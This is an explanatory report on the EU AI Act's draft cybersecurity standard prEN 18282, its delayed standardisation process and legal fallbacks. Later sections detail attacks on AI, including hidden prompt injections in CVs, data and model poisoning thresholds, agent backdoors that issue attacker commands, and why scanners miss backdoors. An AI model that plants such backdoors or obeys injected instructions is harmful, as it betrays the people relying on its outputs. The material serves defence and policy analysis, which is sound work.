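When a working group has finished a draft, CEN and CENELEC submit it to a public enquiry. The national standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye, first collect comments at home and can then comment and vote on the draft. If it becomes a European standard, all of them must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

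prEN 18282 reached this stage on 7 May 2026. The catalogue gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for the step, so the draft was more than eight months late. Even on that schedule, the enquiry would have opened only four days before the Commission's deadline for the finished standard. Lithuania's standards body ran its part of CEN-CENELEC's enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026.

As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the outcome of the enquiry. The catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the standard's projected publication date, but it listed that date before the enquiry closed, so the date is not evidence of a positive result.

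### The decision to skip the formal vote

After an enquiry, the working group ordinarily revises the draft in response to the comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the revised text. This lets critics see whether their objections made any difference.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened the process at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a formal vote. JTC 21 will deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it is to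 start immediately after publication. The boards hoped the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026.

The shortcut saves time by removing the chance to correct a draft in response to comments before it is published. For example, a Dutch expert might notice during the enquiry that a draft lets providers test only against attackers who know nothing about the model, although real attackers could easily learn how it works. The working group could ordinarily correct this before the formal vote, but under the shortcut the Dutch standards body must either oppose the whole draft or accept it and wait for the next version. If the draft passes, the weakness stays in the published standard, which attackers can also read.

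CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. When they took the decision, the high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, and a standard with known faults may have seemed better than none. The postponement to December 2027 has weakened that argument, at least for faults that a few more months of work would fix.

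In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more open.

### Assessment and citation

A finished standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it. The Commission first assesses whether the standard complies with the request and satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The reference contains only the standard's number and title.

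The Commission has completed this step for one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management. Longterm Wiki dates the start of the standard's public enquiry to 30 October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July.

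| Step | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18282, attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Adoption or publication | Adopted 12 July 2026 | Publication projected for 12 January 2027 |
| Legal effect through citation | 14 October 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

EN 18286 does little to show whether a system resists attack. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions cybersecurity among the matters the standard covers, but EN 18286 is about the management system that Article 17 requires. The maker of the border cameras can use it to organise responsibilities and procedures, but not to show that the cameras recognise a man in printed glasses.

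The first standard took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect, which also gives a rough idea of how long citation takes. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 on the projected date and the Commission works at the same pace, citation would follow in mid-April 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have seven and a half months to apply the standard before Article 15 binds them. That may be enough for a company that has followed the drafts, but anyone who waits for the final text would have to design tests, run them and perhaps retrain a model in that time.

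The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the standard's projected publication date. If a further delay pushes publication past that date, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025.

### If the standards are late or inadequate

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write substitute rules itself, called *common specifications*, but only if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with it or do not deal sufficiently with fundamental rights. Second, there must be no cited standard that covers the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period.

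For Article 15(5), the missed deadline of August 2025 meets the condition about the request. The condition about future standards is harder to meet while CEN and CENELEC plan to publish prEN 18282 in January 2027. A negative enquiry result or another long delay would strengthen the Commission's case. The case would also get stronger as December 2027 approaches, because a period that seems reasonable now may seem less so a few weeks before the duty applies.

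Systems that meet common specifications also receive a presumption of conformity. Providers may use another method, but they must justify that it is at least equivalent, which gives common specifications more force than an ordinary voluntary standard. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications. A provider could therefore build its tests around the common specifications and have a harmonised standard replace them a year later.

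Common specifications would reduce delay, because the Commission can adopt them without waiting for national standards bodies to agree. But its experts would have no better basis than JTC 21 for specifying how many attacks a credit-scoring model should withstand.

If a member state or the European Parliament thinks an existing standard is too weak, it can raise a *formal objection* under Regulation 1025/2012. It must explain in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the law. After consulting a committee of member states, the Commission can refuse to cite the standard, withdraw an existing citation, or cite the standard *with restrictions*, so that some parts of it give no presumption of conformity.

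The Commission has cited cybersecurity standards with restrictions before. In January 2025 it cited the EN 18031 series, on the security of internet-connected radio equipment, but withheld the presumption of conformity from products that let users go without a password. It could treat prEN 18282 the same way. If the clauses on data poisoning proved too lenient, for example, the Commission could cite the rest of the standard and leave providers to show by other means that they had dealt with poisoned data.

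A restriction can remove the presumption of conformity from a weak clause, but only a revised standard or a common specification can put a stronger test in its place. Objections also come late, after years of drafting, and the request urges public authorities to take part at every stage to raise problems earlier. This matters more if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, because the Commission's assessment would then be the last chance to deal with a fault that commenters had found in the enquiry.

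### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the basis for this whole procedure. Adach (2026) describes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open source software. The reasons Adach gives for the revision include uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, the spread of common specifications through EU laws, and a system that has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies such as software.

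The Commission currently sends its standards requests to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. One change in the proposal is to provide for "designated" standards organisations, which would apparently allow other bodies to write standards too. For AI security, these could include groups whose members already maintain widely used testing tools, although much would depend on the conditions for designation.

The proposal also links requests to common specifications. Under Article 41, these specifications are a fallback for when the standards bodies fail, but the proposal seems intended to make them a more regular part of the procedure. It would also create a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence for European standardisation, and set new rules on transparency, participation and access to standards.

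The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so prEN 18282 will probably be finished under the present rules. The new regulation could apply to its second version. If the first version is published without a formal vote, JTC 21 would take up the comments from the 2026 enquiry in the second.

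## How the draft standard prEN 18282 works

The draft that CEN and CENELEC sent out in May 2026 gives providers a procedure for dealing with attacks on AI. Providers describe the system and its setting, look for weaknesses and the attacks that could exploit them, judge the risks, choose defences, test them and document the work. The procedure takes up clauses 5 to 12 of the roughly 55-page document.

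Only an outline of CEN-CENELEC's draft is public. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, but only the headings of clauses 5 to 12. The full German edition costs from €149.80.

The enquiry produced little public material on the missing clauses. Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* announced a 28 May webinar with a speaker from the working group, and described the draft as "requirements and controls" against threats such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Danish Standards offers a recording to people who register. The commenting page for the British edition, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, lists no comments, although people could also comment by email.

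The AI Exchange, a free guide to AI security from OWASP, a non-profit group of software security specialists, gives a better clue to the technical content. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, is described by the SANS Institute as co-editor of the AI Act security standard. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that the project had contributed its security framework to the standard, and that an early version had gone to the Commission and EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025. OWASP's *AI Exchange* runs to 383 pages, several times the length of the draft, and the drafters had another 15 months to change their text, so the guide indicates what material they had to work with but doesn't establish what a provider must do.

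### The four principles

The introduction to the draft sets out four principles for interpreting and applying it:

1. The draft applies to high-risk AI systems, and providers can also use it for other AI systems.
2. It deals with AI-specific risks and complements other measures. It does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights.
3. Security techniques are not equally mature or available for every kind of AI. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures that it can justify in the technical documentation.
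4. Nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the draft gives no guarantee against all possible attacks.

Principle 3 matters most in practice because a defence that works for a small image classifier may be unusable for a large language model. A fixed list of techniques would force some providers to either install useless defences or abandon the standard. The principle also lets providers adopt better methods without waiting for the standard to be revised.

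But the principle does not require the alternative to protect people as well as the technique it replaces. Under the Act, by contrast, providers who depart from common specifications are expected to adopt a solution that is at least equivalent. The principle also leaves unclear whether a technique can be "not reasonably attainable" because it costs too much. The numbered clauses may settle these points, but if they do not, two providers could follow the same draft and offer very different levels of protection.

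Principle 4 is easier to defend because Article 15(5) requires resilience, not immunity. The draft's aim is to reduce risk in a proportionate, evidence-based way, in line with the state of the art.

According to its scope statement, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". How demanding these criteria are depends on the goals. For example, "the provider shall look for altered training records" is easier to meet than "altered training records shall not change the model's decisions", even if an assessor can check both objectively. Clause 5.3 is headed "Required outcomes", which suggests that the draft sets some goals itself.

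### The boundary with conventional IT security

The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, which it defines as cybersecurity that is not AI-specific. Conventional cybersecurity requirements still apply to the infrastructure that supports an AI system.

BSI, the British standards body, published the project proposal as *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*. The proposal quotes the Commission's 2022 draft request, which included attacks on "the underlying ICT infrastructure", but its scope statement already mentions only AI-specific vulnerabilities. The 2026 draft repeats that statement almost word for word. CEN-CENELEC's project description for the draft adds that the document is not specific to any sector.

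The exclusion makes sense because established standards already cover passwords, networks and servers, and a second set of rules could contradict them. But an attack on an AI system can start outside the draft's scope, as when an intruder uses a stolen password to alter a training set. A provider who reads only the draft might install good checks on its data but fail to secure access to the database.

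The two fields overlap in places in the draft. One definition covers malicious code that is hidden in a model and runs when the provider loads or executes the model, which is close to ordinary malware. A note on cybersecurity risk also mentions vulnerabilities in the supporting infrastructure. Annex B recommends that companies include AI in their information security management, but the annex is *informative*, meaning that it offers guidance, not binding requirements.

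### Circumstances, vulnerabilities and threats

Suppose a software company sells a program that uses a language model to rank job applications, which makes the program high-risk under Annex III. The company downloaded a pre-trained model and adapted it with employers' past hiring records. Applicants upload their CVs through a public web page. A typical vacancy attracts 400 applications, and the recruiter reads the top 20. The actions described below are ordinary security practice and only illustrate what the draft's headings could mean for this company.

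Clause 6 is about determining the relevant circumstances, and its headings cover the system's scope and operational context, cybersecurity-relevant assets, and operating and deployment circumstances. The company would record that anyone can submit a file, that recruiters rarely look beyond the top 20, and that it retrains the model every three months on new hiring records. The system's assets include those records, the downloaded model, the adapted model and the applicants' personal data. Annex D, on AI-specific assets, is *normative*, so it forms part of the requirements.

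The draft defines "circumstances" narrowly, as specific, short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. Lasting factors belong to the "environment". A sudden rush of applications would be a circumstance, but the permanently open web page would apparently be part of the environment. Nolte, Rateike and Finck read "relevant circumstances" in the Act as everything known and foreseeable that may affect security. A company that applied the draft's definition strictly could overlook the open web page, which matters most to an attacker. The heading "Scope and operational context" suggests that clause 6 itself covers more than short-term conditions.

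Clause 7 deals with vulnerabilities and clause 8 with threats. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, such as a language model's tendency to treat text in a CV as an instruction. A threat is something that could exploit it, such as an applicant who hides an instruction in white text. According to the draft's notes, risks can arise when threats exploit vulnerabilities, and providers can take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control the threats.

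The draft connects the three concepts in several places. Clause 5.2 covers the relationship between them, clause 7.4 links vulnerabilities to threats and measures, and clause 8.4 links threats to vulnerabilities and measures. For the ranking program, the links might look like this:

| Risk | Vulnerability | Threat | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated hiring records | The model learns from whatever outcomes the records contain | A recruitment agency falsely records its own candidates as successful hires | Compare a sample of records with employers' payrolls |
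| Tampered pre-trained model | The adapted model can inherit hidden behaviour | Someone replaces the model on a download site with an altered copy | Check the file against the original supplier's digital signature |
| Hidden instructions in a CV | The model does not reliably separate instructions from content | An applicant adds invisible text that demands first place | Give the model only the text that a reader can see |
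| Leakage of applicants' data | The model can reproduce parts of its training data | A customer's employee questions it about earlier applicants | Remove names and contact details before training |

Such links let a reviewer start from either the vulnerabilities or the measures when checking the work. A vulnerability that no measure addresses is a gap unless the provider can explain why nobody could exploit it. The reviewer may also find measures that are unnecessary because they aren't linked to any threat. The links also show when one measure has to counter several threats. The signature check, for example, catches an altered copy but not a backdoor that the supplier's own employee planted before signing the file.

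The method still depends on the company thinking of each threat. If nobody there thinks of the recruitment agency, the first row will be missing, even if all the other rows are correct. Annex A gives examples of AI-specific threats, vulnerabilities and measures, which should help less experienced providers, but it is informative, meaning it sets no requirements.

### From security risks to risks for people

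Clause 9 turns the list of threats into a list of risks. Its headings cover deciding which cybersecurity risks are relevant, accepting them, and linking them to the risk control measures for the AI system as a whole. The process then continues under prEN 18228, the separate draft on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

prEN 18282 and prEN 18228 treat risk differently. prEN 18282 includes the Act's general definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity. But its definition of *cybersecurity* risk, adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, is based on the "loss or disruption" an incident can cause, and a note refers to harm to an organisation. prEN 18228 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope states that it is not intended for managing the risks organisations face.

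Suppose 8 of the 400 applicants assessed by the ranking program hide instructions in their CVs, a quarter of these attempts work, and none of the successful cheats would otherwise have made the top 20. Two cheats then take places on the recruiter's list. The employer loses an hour or two on pointless interviews, which is a minor disruption. But two other applicants lose their chance of an interview, and this harm adds up if the same program ranks applications for thousands of vacancies. The company has to translate the disruption to the employer into the harm to applicants before it can use prEN 18228 properly.

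Under prEN 18228, the company sets criteria for acceptable risk, analyses and evaluates the risks, reduces them, and then judges each remaining risk and the overall remaining risk. The draft requires the criteria to be objective but does not specify acceptable risk levels, and a single level would make little sense across all high-risk systems. One company could decide that two misplaced applicants per vacancy are acceptable, while a competitor allows only one per hundred vacancies. Each would have to base its criterion on the program's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and take the state of the art into account.

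The formal connection between the drafts is also loose. A *normative reference* makes another document's content part of a standard's own requirements. prEN 18282 has no normative references, and prEN 18228 has only one, to the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The introduction to prEN 18282 recommends using it together with the other AI Act standards, but a provider could follow either draft without the other.

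### Measures against each attack

Clause 10, on selecting and implementing measures, is the longest part of the procedure, at about 12 pages. It has a heading for each of the five items listed in Article 15(5), and under each heading are subheadings for the Act's five verbs (prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for). Some subheadings are numbered differently across editions, so 10.3.2 covers preventing adversarial attacks in the Slovenian edition but detecting them in the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft.

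In prEN 18282, a "measure" can be technical or organisational. The Act's reference to "technical solutions" leaves open whether organisational measures count, but the draft settles this for users of the standard. The ranking company could count as measures both software that searches for suspicious records and the employee who investigates them.

The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's draft defines two of the five verbs, "detect" and "control", and ends before the other three. *Detecting* means using a measure "intended to identify the occurrence or attempted occurrence" of threats or attacks on the system. This includes failed attempts, and according to notes to the definition, detection can take place during training, deployment or operation. The company might compare the text visible on each page of a CV with the text in the file, and alert the recruiter when they differ.

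A *control* is a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of threats or attacks over time. It helps the system keep operating within acceptable risk levels by making attacks less likely to spread, recur or cause wider damage. If some hidden instructions escape detection, the company could limit the damage by having recruiters read a random selection of CVs from outside the top 20. The definition confirms the more natural reading of the Act's "control for".

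Both definitions depend on what a measure is intended to do, so a program that finds only one in ten hidden instructions still counts as a detection measure. This is a sensible way to define a category, but a provider could list measures that hardly work under every heading in clause 10. Whether the standard prevents this depends on the wording of clause 10 and the testing in clause 11.

Language models also have their own heading, 10.6, on threats related to generative AI, which takes up a page at most and is not divided by the five verbs. The draft's definitions include *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the system later processes, such as a document. The hidden text in a CV fits that definition and is also an input designed to make the model err, so the company would be wise to consult both 10.3 and 10.6.

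Principle 3 could apply to the downloaded model if the company wants to search it for hidden behaviour but finds no technique that works on a model of that size. The company might instead accept models only from suppliers whose files it can authenticate, and have a person review any ranking that changes sharply after an update. It should state in its justification that neither step would reliably reveal a backdoor planted by the supplier. No independent expert has to read that justification before the program goes on sale.

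### Testing and documentation

Clause 11 covers verification and testing in three or four pages. It has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, the exploitation of models or algorithms, and *red-team testing*, in which testers act as attackers. The part on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests and assumptions about what the attacker knows. The final heading covers acceptance criteria, which a result must meet to count as a pass.

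The ranking company could plan one test for each of its four risks:

- add false hiring records to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the agency's candidates rise;
- plant a known backdoor in a copy of the downloaded model and see whether the company's own checks find it;
- add hidden instructions to real CVs and measure how far they move up the ranking;
- place invented applicants in the training data and try to extract their details.

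The heading "Composite and red-team testing" points to attacks that combine several of these. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction that makes the program include another applicant's details in its summary for the recruiter. Separate tests for hidden instructions and for data leakage could both miss this attack.

Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", presumably refers to events after which a provider must test again. For this company, the obvious trigger is the retraining every three months, since each new batch of hiring records could be poisoned. A new way of hiding text in a CV might be another, even if the program has not changed.

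Clause 12, on documentation, follows the order of the earlier clauses, with headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures, testing and the instructions for use. A market surveillance authority that investigated the ranking program could use these records to trace a hidden instruction from the weakness that allowed it through to the test of the defence against it. The records help an authority find weak arguments but do not strengthen them.

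The instructions for use are the part that employers see. The company might tell them not to reject anyone based on rank alone, to keep the warning about hidden text switched on, and to report rankings that look wrong. Some of the company's measures work only if employers follow these instructions. For instance, selecting CVs at random is useless if the recruiter never opens them.

### The link to quality management

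The quality management standard, EN 18286, is meant to give providers a way to choose the right standards and keep applying them after the product is on sale. Its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), describes how the standard fits with the other AI Act standards.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the quality management draft the structural backbone of the set. Under clause 4.4.2 of that draft, a provider identifies the essential requirements that apply to each of its AI systems. Under clause 4.4.3, it chooses how to comply with them, for instance by following harmonised standards. The ranking company could select both prEN 18282 and prEN 18228 here, which would make up for the missing references between them. It would then have to turn the chosen methods into concrete requirements for the program.

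The quality management draft also covers the supply chain, changes to AI systems, and monitoring after sale. If applicants discovered a new place to hide instructions, the company would need procedures for noticing the trend and acting on it. If an attacker extracted applicants' personal data, this could be a *serious incident*, a category that includes breaches of legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. The company would have to investigate whether its program caused the breach. Once it had established a causal link, or judged one reasonably plausible, it would have to report the incident to the authorities within 15 days.

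Some employers may run the program on their own computers, where the company cannot see the CVs or the rankings. Under the quality management draft, if the provider cannot monitor a system without the deployer's help, the instructions for use must include suitable monitoring requirements where these are necessary to reduce risk.

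## Poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained models

A model learns from false examples as readily as from true ones. Suppose a recruitment agency slips false records into the training data of the CV-ranking program, and in these records every applicant who used a certain rare phrase became an excellent hire. The model learns to reward the phrase because doing so fits these records better. Since the phrase appears nowhere else in the data, this hardly changes how the model ranks other CVs.

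The phrase now triggers a backdoor, as the patterned glasses did at the border. Poisoning can also make a model perform worse in general, but a provider has a fair chance of noticing that. A tester can notice a backdoor only by hitting on its trigger or finding some other trace of it.

Article 15(5) refers to manipulating the "training data set". The definition in CEN-CENELEC's draft also covers data that the system uses at inference (while producing its outputs) or retrieves from elsewhere. For example, the ranking program might look up an employer's list of required skills before it scores each CV. Someone who alters the list changes the ranking without changing the model, so retraining would not help. If the altered text contains instructions to the model, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection. The wider definition is sensible, since the first sentence of Article 15(5) covers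 such an attack anyway. But the draft's scope statement keeps the Act's narrower wording, so a provider could read clause 10.1, on data poisoning, in either the narrower or the wider sense.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. By that measure, large models seem hard to poison, because even 0.1 per cent of their training text is more than an attacker could plausibly write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or double that. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination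 three times, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in *fine-tuning*, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, as many providers of high-risk systems do. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack.

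This undermines any acceptance criterion stated as a percentage of the data. Suppose a standard let providers leave 0.001 per cent of their training text unchecked. If poisoned documents were of the average length used in the experiment, the unchecked text could hold about 70 of them for the smallest model, fewer than the number that failed, and about 1,550 for the largest, six times the number that worked. Percentages still make sense for poisoning that only lowers general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the loss of quality to the poisoned share of the data by a power law, though the exponent varies with model size and training length.

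A fixed count would not be safe either. The figure of 250 holds for one simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable product.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor with a more harmful behaviour survives later clean training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then put each model through three stages of clean training as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a kind of file path that can turn up in ordinary work. When it appeared, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 and 13.1 per cent for the smaller models. The largest model's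 success rate per attempt could be as low as 8 per cent, but an attacker may need only one success. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models in capability tests.

The amount of poisoned data was also far larger, at roughly half a million documents. The researchers then cut it to 2,500 short documents, which together contain about as much text as the 250 in the earlier experiment. In a single training run with this smaller set, a backdoor with a rarer trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, down from 20 per cent with the full set. More complex behaviour apparently requires more poisoned data.

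It is not settled whether larger models are more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned text on public discussion pages taught models to favour one named entity over another. After further training on instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. Perhaps later training can correct a preference that shows in ordinary answers but not a backdoor, because it never encounters the trigger. Hu and colleagues could not afford to test models as large as those leading companies sell. For now, a usable criterion would have to specify the behaviour, the number of poisoned items and the training stage at which they enter.

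### Measures under clauses 10.1 and 10.2

For the ranking program, common security measures would fit under the draft's headings as follows:

| Heading | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Record where each hiring record came from and who has changed it | Accept models only from suppliers who sign their files and document their training |
| Detect | Filter out malformed records and look for sources with unusual outcomes | Scan the model for triggers |
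| Respond | Suspend the model that learned from the suspect records | Withdraw the component and warn the supplier |
| Resolve | Delete the records and retrain | Replace the component and adapt the new one |
| Control | Cap the number of records from any one source | Have a recruiter confirm unusual rankings |

Provenance records matter most, because a company can't delete an agency's false data if it doesn't know which data the agency supplied. Data from a respectable source can still be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

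How well a filter works depends heavily on the kind of trigger. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), which concerns models that handle both text and images, reports that a gibberish detector flagged 70 per cent of prompts in which look-alike characters served as the trigger, but only 4 to 6 per cent of those with an inserted word. Even a filter that catches 70 per cent gives limited protection when the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, because the attacker can publish more. To get 250 through, they would need to publish about 830.

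"Retrain" can mean continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data, or going back to a version that predates the poison and training again without the bad records. Continuing to train takes little compute but is unreliable. It slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but those planted by Hu and colleagues survived three stages of it. The border cameras would face the same problem, since in *IU* (2026), a study of image models, neither fine-tuning nor two other standard removal methods got rid of the backdoor. Going back to an earlier version is safer, but it requires the provider to have kept that version and to know when the poison arrived.

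Limits on damage work even when the trigger is unknown. The draft includes the words "Impact limitation" in its heading for "control" under model poisoning. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, restricting what the agent may do and asking a person to confirm risky steps.

### Searching the finished model

A provider can test its defences on deliberately poisoned copies, and it can also search a finished model for a backdoor that somebody else planted. The heading of clause 11.4, on testing resistance to poisoning, fits both methods. For a downloaded component whose training data it has never seen, the provider can only search for a backdoor.

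Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for such searches. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and looks for fragments that affect the model as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

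The scanner needs the model's files, and Microsoft tested it only on language models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also works less well when there is no fixed phrase or output to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the same idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. One of the 512 texts sampled from the model came near the trigger.

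Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a larger test from about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has the model's parameters and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison, which is roughly the position of a provider with a downloaded model. Programs that search for a prompt by optimisation never recovered the planted trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. Trying candidates one at a time recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put it on the list of about 24,000 candidates. A real auditor can't be sure the trigger is on the list, and if it were a pair of tokens from that list, there would be 576 million pairs to try.

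*You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes research showing that fine-tuning can itself activate a dormant backdoor in a pre-trained model. A company that scans a model on arrival and then fine-tunes it would have tested only the dormant version, so it should scan again afterwards.

### Partition and vote

A provider can also limit the effect of a given amount of poisoned data without having to find it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a method in which a fixed rule assigns each training item to one of many groups, based only on the item's own content. The provider trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every decision. An item that an attacker adds or removes can then affect only one model's vote.

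Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 to refuse a loan. At worst, each item that the attacker adds or removes moves one vote from the majority to the minority, which cuts the lead by two. After 199 such changes the vote is 501 to 499 and the loan is still refused. One more could produce a tie. In general, if the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the decision is safe against at least

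*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 1) / 2⌋

additions or removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. An edited item can count as two changes, because the edit takes the old version out of one group and may put the new version into another. The vote of 700 to 300 therefore survives any 99 edited items, or 199 if the rule keeps edited items in the same group.

This has been proven to hold whichever items the attacker chooses. The provider can work out *r* for each decision from the votes alone, even if its data is already poisoned. The proof also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not fool models trained without poisoned data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The vote gives no guarantee against adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool even clean models.

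The price is accuracy. Levine and Feizi tried the method on three sets of images:

| Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Added or removed images that half of test decisions withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| 50,000 small colour photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 small colour photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
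| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Using more models allows a bigger lead in the vote but leaves each model with fewer examples. The best of these ensembles misclassifies three in ten of the photographs even without an attack. A much better method may not exist. If the unproven conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the underlying models learn efficiently enough from few examples.

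Good provenance can make the guarantee stronger. If the provider knows that its photographs are genuine and only the labels may be false, all the models can learn from the full set of unlabelled photographs. Levine and Feizi trained 1,000 models this way and reached 89 per cent accuracy on the same photographs, and half of the decisions withstood 392 changed labels.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to text. They distinguish a guarantee that the output stays the same from a guarantee that it does not become one particular harmful output. The second guarantee is often the one that matters, and for agents that call software tools, they could certify it against changes to up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset. Against practical backdoor attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48 per cent to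 below 6 per cent. But the provider has to run many models for every answer, and the resulting delay remains unsolved.

Voting also fails to protect against a compromised component that all the voters share. If the ranking company downloads one language model and adapts it separately to 50 groups of hiring records, the vote limits the effect of false hiring records, but a backdoor in the downloaded model reaches all 50 voters.

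### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Searching such a component for backdoors has a theoretical limit as well as practical ones. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the loan amount. The bank wants to know whether its model has such a backdoor.

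Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They prove two results, which differ in what the tester may see:

- If the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. The trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.
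- If the tester can also inspect the parameters and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple learning methods, including one kind of network with a single hidden layer. Here the trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

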